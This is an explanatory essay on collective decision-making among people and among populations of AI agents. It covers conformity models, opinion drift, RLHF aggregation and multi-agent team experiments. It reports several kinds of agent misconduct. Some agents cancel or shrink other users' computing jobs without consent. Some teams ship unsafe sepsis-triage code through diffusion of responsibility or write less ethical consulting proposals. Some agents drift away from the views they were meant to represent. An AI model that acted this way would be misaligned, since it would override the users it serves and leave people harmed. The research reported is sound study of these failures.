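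When the right answer is harder to demonstrate, groups can do worse than individuals. Argote and colleagues (1986) asked people to guess someone's profession from a short description and from how common each profession was in the pool. Individuals tend to rely too heavily on the description, and groups relied on it even more. Questions of value are usually harder to settle than the Linda problem.

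In 2012, Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed economic experiments and found that groups usually behave more like the rational, self-interested players of game theory than individuals do. This is partly because groups reason better and partly because they are more selfish. In many experiments, they trust strangers with less money than individuals do. Deciding as a group may therefore make people both more consistent and less kind.

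*Decision Rules and Group Rationality* (2013) compared 176 groups with their own members on standard tests of biased reasoning. Groups that had to decide jointly beat their average member by a wider margin than groups in which one person consulted the others and then decided, but on average neither kind did better than its best member. According to the paper, people often get slow and ambiguous feedback on their decisions, whereas a colony that picks a bad nest soon suffers for it.

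Groups are not clearly better than individuals at obeying expected utility theory. Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro (2005) found that established couples who chose between gambles together broke its rules in much the same ways as individuals. Bettina Rockenbach and colleagues (2007) found that teams were no more consistent with the theory than individuals, although the teams earned more on average while taking less risk.

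Household budgets provide some of the best evidence about conflicting values. If a household has one fixed set of preferences, its purchases must obey a symmetry rule. Suppose the price of wine rises slightly and the household gets just enough money to make up for it. The change in how much bread it buys must equal the change in how much wine it buys when the price of bread rises by the same amount, again with compensation. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori (1998) tested this rule on Canadian spending surveys and found that it held for people living alone but not for couples. The couples' spending did fit a model in which each partner has stable preferences and the two bargain efficiently. In that model, the weight given to each partner's preferences can shift as prices and incomes change.

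A British reform in the late 1970s shows how such a shift can happen. The government replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. The family's choices changed because the money now reached the mother first, and nothing suggests that the parents' own tastes had changed.

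## What happens to the values of AI agents that influence one another?

Researchers can restart a population of AI agents from any mix of opinions and run it hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a human group. They can also measure how each agent responds to every possible state of the group, and use this to predict where the group will end up. The populations studied so far often settle on a single view, sometimes one that their members are inclined to reject.

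### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran populations of 50 agents on nine language models. Each run offered two opposing opinions from a list of 100 pairs, such as rehabilitative and punitive justice, renewable energy and fossil fuels, or cats and dogs. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of the other 49 under made-up names, and told it to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own previous answer. The researchers did not ask it to agree with anyone.

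One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B started out evenly divided, they always converged on gender self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended at each extreme, and when 90% did, nearly every run stayed with it. Renewable energy prevailed from every starting mix. The outcome also depended on the model. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B always moved towards gender self-identification, whatever the starting mix.

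One formula fits almost all of the 900 combinations of model and opinion pair. Call the two opinions A and B, and let $m$ be the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, so that $m$ runs from −1 (everyone holds B) to 1 (everyone holds A). The probability that an agent picks A is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + \tanh \beta(m+h)\bigr].$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent is equally likely to pick A or B. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, it picks A 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided, but only 4% of the time when they all hold B. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the way the others do while an outside field pulls them all in one direction.

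### How a population gets stuck

On the scale from −1 to 1, an agent's answer averages $2P - 1$, which equals $\tanh\beta(m+h)$. A population can therefore come to rest wherever

$$m = \tanh \beta(m+h).$$

Suppose the agents lean towards A. There is always a resting point at which most of them hold A. A second resting point, at which most hold B, exists only if the S-shaped curve reaches down to the straight line $m$ somewhere on B's side. In the borderline case the curve just touches the line, so the two have the same slope there. The line's slope is 1 and the curve's is $\beta(1-m^2)$, which gives $|m| = \sqrt{1-1/\beta}$. Putting this back into the equation gives the strongest leaning that a majority can hold down:

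$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, the square root is 0.71 and its inverse tanh is 0.88, so $h_c = 0.71 - 0.88/2 \approx 0.27$. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the curve is never steep enough for the population to get stuck.

To see the difference the threshold makes, take two large populations with $\beta = 2$ in which everyone starts with B. For simplicity, let all the agents answer at once in each round:

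| Round | Share holding A if $h = 0.2$ | Share holding A if $h = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 6% | 29% |
| 12 | 6% | 57% |
| 14 | 6% | 98% |

The agents in the two populations are not very different. In an evenly divided group, those in the first would pick A 69% of the time and those in the second 77%. Yet the second population escapes, slowly at first and then suddenly, while the first does not. If the first population were small, it might still escape eventually through a run of lucky answers.

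Stronger conformity lets a majority hold down much stronger leanings:

| Conformity $\beta$ | Strongest leaning that can stay suppressed | How often such an agent picks A in an evenly divided group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

So at $\beta = 4$, a population can remain almost unanimous for B even though each member would pick A about 98 times in 100 if the group were evenly divided. The anchored members in the Friedkin–Johnsen model never get stuck like this, because they respond in proportion to others' opinions and so have only one resting point. These agents' own leaning also pulls on them, but their S-shaped response to others can create a second resting point. A minority of members who never change their answers can then cause a shift that lasts after they leave.

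De Marzo and colleagues found that a population of agents can get stuck on more than 60% of opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. On a typical pair, most of the nine models were in or near the region where this can happen. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to conform less and had fewer such pairs. To check the threshold for getting stuck, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started 95% of the agents on the side the model leaned against. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the agents stayed on that side from those where they recovered.

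The paper calls this "collective misalignment", though it can be harmless. The term covers any population that ends up somewhere other than where it would have gone from an even start, including one that settles on pasta when its members lean towards pizza. The researchers estimated $h$ from answers that agents gave after reading a list of other agents' opinions, so it may not reflect what the model would tell a user who asks privately.

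Even so, a stuck population fails the test of faithfulness about as badly as a collective can, because it stably holds a view that every member leans against. The agents also have no good reason to defer to one another. All 50 run on the same model and none has private information, so an agent can't learn anything about the question from the other 49 opinions that it couldn't have worked out by itself.

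### A thousand agents with nothing to disagree about

Conformity can produce unanimity even when the agents have no leaning. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents two meaningless options and again showed each one what all the others had chosen. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

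Complete agreement gets harder as a group grows, because one stray answer is enough to spoil it. When everyone else agrees, an agent strays with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ agents contains about $N e^{-2\beta}$ strays at any time. This number drops below one when

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

A group of 50 therefore needs a $\beta$ of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports the resulting limits on group size: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size in the study.

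An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), also looked at what happens to groups above their limit. The researchers gave a population of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B some time to agree. Any group that failed was split by opinion, and each part tried again, until the remaining groups, one of which had 25 members, were small enough to agree.

The researchers compare the limits with the 150 to 300 people who can supposedly maintain an informal human group. But those people have to keep up relationships, while the agents only had to read a list, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether AI societies would hold together. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can cooperate on complex tasks.

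The two studies had different results on how group size affects conformity. In the earlier one, most models followed the majority less closely in large groups. In the later one, with groups of up to 500, conformity stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, while the models' own leanings weakened. The later study used newer models and real opinions instead of meaningless options, and either difference could explain the different results. If the later result holds generally, large populations are more likely to get stuck than small ones.

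The most important result for a collective's values may be that the agreement is arbitrary. Two groups of 1,000 identical agents could each become permanently unanimous, but on different options, because of who happened to answer first. Someone who saw only one group might think its members agreed out of conviction.

### When a bigger group wants something else

Agents can also develop a group preference without seeing the group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a naming game in random pairs. The two agents each chose one of two words at the same time, gaining points if the words matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and didn't know that it belonged to a population.

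The researchers measured how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history of up to five encounters. There are only 1,365 such histories, so they could simulate the game without running the models each time. The simulations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's description of the study for City St George's, University of London.

The choices that agents made before they had any history did not reliably predict where the group would end up. In groups of 24, both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o showed three different effects:

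| Word pair | First choices of single agents | What interaction did |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | lean towards "Mexican" | strengthened the preference |
| White, African | no clear preference | created one for "African" |
| straight, gay | lean towards "straight" | reversed it to "gay" |

A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it responds to experience. In an invented example, agents with no history choose word A 60% of the time and word B otherwise. After a match they repeat the word, and after a mismatch they choose B 80% of the time. In the first round, 36% of agents match on A and 48% are in mismatched pairs, so in the second round only $0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.2 = 46\%$ choose A. The share then falls to 31% and 18%, and A eventually dies out, which nobody could have predicted from the agents' first choices alone.

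Group size matters because chance has less effect in large groups. Two agents who happen to match on A may stick with it, but in a population of thousands such accidents cancel out and the systematic tendency determines the outcome. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reports that GPT-4o populations settled on "African" over "White" 63% of the time at the smallest size shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as they grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it. In a few cases, such as Llama with "old" and "young", large populations never settled.

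Flint and colleagues say that their kind of misalignment is internal to the game and need not involve any conflict with human values. Choosing the word "gay" to win points in a matching game expresses no view about anybody. But the agents had memories and a reason to coordinate, which answers one objection to the experiments with lists of opinions. When agents also briefly justified their choices, the researchers again found that interaction created preferences that grew stronger with size. They have not yet established whether reversals occur in that version.

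### Better at mathematics, further to the right

Real agents usually exchange reasons as well as votes. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated about 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. In each of eight rounds, every agent sent its neighbours a two-sentence message with its current answer and one argument for it, then answered again after reading the messages it received. Some questions were competition mathematics problems with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and each agent had the worked solution to a different problem as its "expertise". Others were political statements, which each agent judged on behalf of a particular person, using a profile of that person's background, politics and personality.

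Contact helped the agents on the mathematics problems. In all four models used in the main experiments, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Neighbours with the correct answer also had more influence. For GPT-4o-mini, a friendly neighbour who was right had about 11% more influence than one who was wrong. This resembles the estimation experiments with people, in which the more accurate members changed their estimates less and so drew the others towards the truth.

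On political statements, there was no correct answer to supply the extra pull, but opinions moved in a consistent direction anyway. The researchers used 12 statements for this comparison, six on which agreement leans left and six on which it leans right, so a general tendency to agree would cancel out:

| Model | Communities with a right-leaning majority at the start | After eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
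|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

Majority influence alone does not explain the drift, because GPT-4o-mini's communities mostly started on the left and still moved right. El and colleagues suggest that interaction amplifies biases in the underlying models, but they do not identify where those biases come from. Twelve statements are also too few to show that agents would drift right on politics in general.

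That the agents' views shifted in a consistent direction matters more here than which direction it was. Each agent's task was to express a specific person's views, and that person's profile did not change between rounds. If people sent such agents to negotiate for them, the agents might gradually stop representing them, through the same exchange of messages that improves their answers to factual questions. A designer cannot simply keep the helpful influence and block the harmful kind, because both come as a neighbour's opinion with a reason.

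The prompt labelled some messages as coming from sources the agent tended to disagree with, but in most cases these messages still attracted the agent slightly or had almost no effect. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly moved away from them, and only on political statements. Takács and colleagues similarly found that people did not move away from the opinions of partners they disliked. With strong attraction and weak repulsion, most communities moved toward consensus, though not always the same one. Four runs of an identical community often developed differently.

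Both halves of the study exaggerate how changeable the agents are. The researchers kept only questions that the agents had answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly, because otherwise there would have been little change to study. They also told the agents to answer the mathematics problems without working them out. An agent that can solve a problem alone gains less from its neighbours' answers, and one with a settled political view is less likely to be swayed by them.

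### The agent who knows something the others don't

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested several of the company's newer models on hidden profiles, which many groups of people and of older AI agents fail. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted.

Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Li and colleagues had found that neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicted how well it did in such groups. Anthropic's results suggest that sufficiently capable models do better in groups, but even the best model was less accurate when its agents had to talk to one another than when a single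 agent had all the facts.

Making agents take a lone dissenter more seriously could help, but Anthropic warns that it would also make them easier to deceive. It tested that risk separately by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

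The same model did well on both tests, so it must have been better than the others at judging when a report deserved trust, not simply more trusting or more suspicious. That is encouraging for collectives of more capable agents, because many disputes about values depend on facts that only some members know. But both tests had correct answers, so an agent could find out whom to believe by examining the evidence. That would not settle a dispute between two members who agree on all the facts but want different things.

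### Members who were alike before they met

Agents may agree without influencing one another. Two copies of one model differ only in their instructions, the text they have read and the randomness in how they choose words. When these are similar, the copies make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate branches of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents could write any short story they liked, and several called theirs "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

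Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many models open-ended requests and found that the answers were strikingly similar, both across models and within each model. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. De Marzo and colleagues found that when one model leaned towards an opinion, most other models tended to lean the same way, especially those from the same family. They attribute this to companies training models on overlapping text and with similar aims.

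Agreement among AI agents is weaker evidence than their number suggests because their errors are correlated. Similar agents also make the same mistake at the same time. Anthropic let agents compete for limited computing capacity with no way to coordinate, and many of them started asking for it about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Similarity can have advantages too. Members who share a leaning have less to disagree about, and if the leaning is good, a population that follows it will usually do well. The danger is that no member will notice when the leaning is bad. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

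### Agents that can think, and agents outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from agents that were given very little information. De Marzo and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, gave them a few lines of instructions, and made them choose one of two labels. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings they tried, but changing the wording could move an opinion pair into or out of the region where populations get stuck. The evidence that agents tend to conform is therefore stronger than the evidence about which opinions this affects.

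An agent given time to reason might notice that 49 copies of itself don't provide 49 independent opinions. It might also think up reasons to agree with them, as the two copies discussing the wartime dilemma did when they cited each other's rising scores. Nobody has yet rerun the experiments on stuck populations with reasoning turned on, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

There is some evidence that newer models also respond to their neighbours in a regular way, even when a community mixes two models. El and colleagues built communities of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A formula with the same S-shape predicted the agents' next opinions with a balanced accuracy of about 80%, where guessing would score 50%. But accurate predictions do not show that the communities drifted or got stuck.

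The forced choice between two options is a larger limitation. An agent that is unsure or would prefer a compromise has to pick a side, which can make a slight leaning look like a commitment. Preferences also cannot form a cycle when there are only two options. These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether a population's views are stable and faithful to its members, but almost none about whether its views on many connected questions would be coherent.

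Social networks for AI agents, of which Moltbook is the best known, may be a more realistic setting for studying influence. De Marzo and colleagues cite research that found structures and statistical patterns on Moltbook much like those of human networks. These patterns describe how agents post and connect, but they don't show whether contact changes what the agents value. If a thousand agents on Moltbook express the same opinion, they may have persuaded one another, they may run on similar models and have held it all along, or their owners may have told them what to write. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what opinion each agent expressed before it joined.

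## What follows for aligning AI with groups and aligning groups of AIs?

AI agents already have leanings before they first interact, and these come partly from the pooled judgments of many people, which companies use to train models. "Collective alignment" can mean aligning an AI with the values of a group of people, or aligning the joint behaviour of a group of AIs. An AI that serves many people needs a rule for combining what they want. AIs in a group may share a goal and still do harm because none of them checks the result.

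### How a reward model counts votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, which gives each answer a score, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The standard reward model assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

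$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Each answer has one score, whoever is judging it, so real disagreement looks like noise around a single opinion.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use voting theory to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them. Otherwise the training method decides by default. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the default way of combining judgments is the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. The reward model's best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted share of wins equal to its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so ranking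 answers by score gives the Borda ranking. The proof assumes plenty of data and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to fast for a week, and the developer collects comparisons of three answers:

| Answer | Rank for 60% of people | Rank for 40% of people | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the method and the risks | 1 | 3 | 60% | 1.24 |
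| Refuses, but gives a helpline number | 2 | 1 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Refuses without a word of explanation | 3 | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The 60% want the explanation and dislike both refusals, but the chatbot learns to refuse and give the number. The fitted scores imply that people choose this refusal over the explanation 58% of the time, when 60% chose the explanation.

The explanation lost because the Borda count is sensitive to options that cannot win. Without the curt refusal, it would have won 60 to 40. Chatbots usually write the candidate answers themselves, so the result may depend on how many versions of a refusal they happen to produce. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though somebody still has to define when two answers are nearly the same.

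Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for university applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Suppose mentioning it lowers utility by one unit for each of the richer 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 20 units for each of the others. The average user gains $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

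They also point out that people have a reason to lie. If the 60% who want the fasting advice pretended to prefer the curt refusal to the polite one, the advice would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the developer adopts the preferences of one randomly chosen person.

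### Breaking a unanimous vote

An ordinary Borda count never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, so it meets the Pareto condition. Real reward models may not, because they also have to score answers that nobody has compared and so cannot set each score separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose scores are weighted sums of an answer's features. It proves that the usual ways of fitting the weights can reverse a unanimous preference, because one set of weights has to fit every comparison and some comparisons influence the weights more than others. The usual methods can also fail to recover the majority's ranking, even when that ranking contains no cycle and the model can express it.

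Arrow's theorem doesn't make these failures unavoidable, since Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that avoids both. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that developers can avoid them by reweighting the standard method. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) develops this approach. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that reduces the number of violations without ruling them out. The theorems show that the standard method can fail in this way, but not how often commercial models fail in this way.

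*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much utility users can lose on average. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$. That is 2.5 at $\beta = 5$, so users might get only 40% of the average utility they could have had.

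The standard method does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and can grow exponentially with $\beta$ once the chatbot also has to stay close to the model it started from, as developers normally require. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the $\beta/2$ limit in both cases. It trains the chatbot towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. In the fasting example it gives the explanation, which beats each refusal head to head. Faced with the council's cycle, it would recommend the park, the library and the car park a third of the time each. The mix is stable, but the answer any one user gets is random. These are worst cases, and a 2026 follow-up to the study is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so how well the standard method does isn't settled.

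Developers can also collect more informative feedback. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Developers must then openly choose whether to aim for a high average or for an outcome that leaves nobody badly off.

A reward model can also represent disagreement. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on comparisons that people had judged partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard model rated the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A version that estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the low end did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower than the standard model's, at 66% compared with 68%.

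### Asking the public for rules

People can also vote on general rules. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers by a written list of principles. Anthropic's researchers admitted choosing the first list "in a fairly ad-hoc way", and Conitzer's group cites two later projects as more principled.

In one of them, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on Polis, a website that sorts people into groups by how they vote. The researchers favoured statements with support in every group. Roughly, this means multiplying the groups' levels of support, as in this invented case:

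| | Support in a group of 800 | Support in a group of 200 | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle X | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Principle Y | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Y ranks far above X even though fewer people support it. The rule protects a small group from a large one, but it comes close to giving each group a veto. The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups.

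The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well on tests of mathematics and language. The public's list omitted principles that divided the groups, such as putting the needs of marginalised communities first. Any rule that demands wide agreement leaves contested questions open, but the model still has to respond when a user asks about them.

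In the other project, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public input. One team asked 500 Americans which values a chatbot should follow in particular situations, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. It then showed them stories of people who had moved from one value to another, and asked whether those people had become wiser. Because this method combines judgments about moral growth instead of plain preferences, it resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition on a small, practical scale, though the judgments still come from people as they are now.

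### When an AI shapes the values it follows

Surveys and comparisons record people's values at one time, and the AI may then change those values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's political views, and in which short conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

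Their model gives everyone a personal assistant. In each period, a person's values $V$ change by

$$\Delta V = w_s(\bar V - V) + \alpha(M - V) + w_l(E - V),$$

plus a little random exploration. Here $\bar V$ is the average of the person's social contacts, $M$ is the assistant's picture of the person's values, and $E$ is the set of values that would serve the person best in current conditions. The weights $w_s$, $\alpha$ and $w_l$ are the strength of social influence, of the assistant's influence, and of learning from experience. The assistant meanwhile moves $M$ a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $V$.

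If conditions change at a steady speed $v$ and everyone is in the same position, social influence cancels out. Solving the equations then shows that people's values trail behind conditions by

$$\frac{v}{w_l}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $v = 0.01$, $w_l = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the assistant's speed of updating makes a large difference:

| Assistant | Distance between people's values and what conditions call for |
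|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Updates quickly ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.14 |
| Updates slowly ($\lambda = 0.02$) | 1.10 |

Values run from −1 to 1, so the last gap is more than half the scale. The slow assistant reflects what the person used to think and keeps pulling them back toward it. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. How much the person uses the assistant depends on how well it matches them, not on how well either fits the world, so both can fall behind the world while the person trusts the assistant completely.

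The assistant's pull works much like the anchor in the Friedkin–Johnsen model: it protects people from meaningless pushes but also holds them back when they have good reason to change. But an assistant that updates quickly accepts a person's new values whether they came from an argument or from manipulation, and the equations don't distinguish between the two. They also treat $E$ as the right place to be, which makes more sense for coordination norms than for moral questions. If conditions begin to reward cruelty, people are better for having values that lag behind, and Tomašev's team acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

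### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team?

Developers mostly test alignment on one agent talking to one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models to see whether the results carry over to teams of cooperative agents that all run on the same model.

In the first task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Both are impossible together, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The result therefore shows which goal the agents sacrificed. A team had a manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight coders. The table gives the share of sepsis cases that the teams'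 programs caught, in percentage points above or below a single agent's:

| Model | Plain team | With group chat | With a safety document | With a safety lead | With document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −5 | −6 | +19 | +25 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −20 | −20 | −13 | −7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −38 | −28 | +3 | +1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −1 | +4 | +15 | +18 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | +2 | +6 | −5 | +6 |

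The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on the second, which was to write a program that recommends news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. On that task, its teams scored 3 points below a single agent on safety, while teams on the other models scored 12 to 17 points below. In a third task, teams wrote ten consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Opus 4.7 teams showed some gap, and teams on the other models showed less. So neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its behaviour in a team on a different task predicts how it will behave in a team.

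Srinivasan's group attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s in bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. A coder with one-eighth of the program may never run all of it. One who does, and sees it sending sick patients home, may decide the fault lies in another coder's part. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the catch rate was on average 24 points higher for single agents than for plain teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points. The explanation fits the news task less well, since the behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap there, which could be due to chance. The researchers also observed the behaviours without controlling them,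 so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

All of this can happen even when every agent is well aligned. Users usually want an agent to stay within its assignment, and an agent that rewrote others' work whenever it disagreed would be dangerous in other settings.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable: having agents review one another's work, telling reviewers to look for safety problems, and telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system. Appointing a safety lead, one coder who had to make the finished program safe and could change any file, worked better. The best results came from adding a document where the manager listed the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document seems to work differently, by making agents more cautious without making them test more. Srinivasan and colleagues used a single agent's score as the target, but a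 higher score is not necessarily better. For example, a program can catch every case by treating everybody, at a cost of $4,000 a patient.

### Agents that serve different people

Those teams at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent its own user and made the users compete for something scarce. They compared these teams with one coordinator acting for everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

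| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team that can talk | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | a lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Time to test code before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | a common order of priority (97% with a lead who drops the last item) |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% of patients handled properly | 71% | firm instructions on booking (95%) |
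| Group meals and trips | honours a user's special request about twice as often as the team | | blocking payment until the agent has read its messages |

Teams failed in different ways on different tasks. In the computing budget task, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. In the clinic task, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment, even when one agent had all the facts. When arranging meals, agents often paid before reading the message that contained the request.

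Naming a lead helped where nobody was setting priorities. Letting only a lead pay for the meals made almost no difference, since a lead who hasn't read the messages makes the same mistake. Messaging didn't always help either. At the clinic, where all agents could see shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging (81%) than with it (70%).

A coordinator's high score also depends on a choice about values that the score doesn't show. In the computing-budget experiment, Paliskara and colleagues assigned each job a value and added the values up, as in Harsanyi's sum. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run, and such runs usually scored higher. Opus 5 agents never did this, and they shared the benefits more evenly than the Sonnet and GPT agents. A higher total can therefore leave some users worse off, and those users may not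 agree that the group did better.

### Which precautions have evidence behind them?

The research on people and on AI agents suggests five precautions, but researchers have tried only some of them on working AI teams:

| Precaution | Tested on AI teams? | Main reason to expect it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents judge alone before contact | no, only inferred | it prevents cascades in theory, and separate groups of people keep useful diversity |
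| Teams mix different models | no, only inferred | members with different weaknesses make fewer shared mistakes |
| No agent has much influence over the others' views | no, only inferred | one popular member's error can spoil a whole network's estimate |
| One named agent answers for the result | yes, with mixed results | it restored testing and fixing in the sepsis teams |
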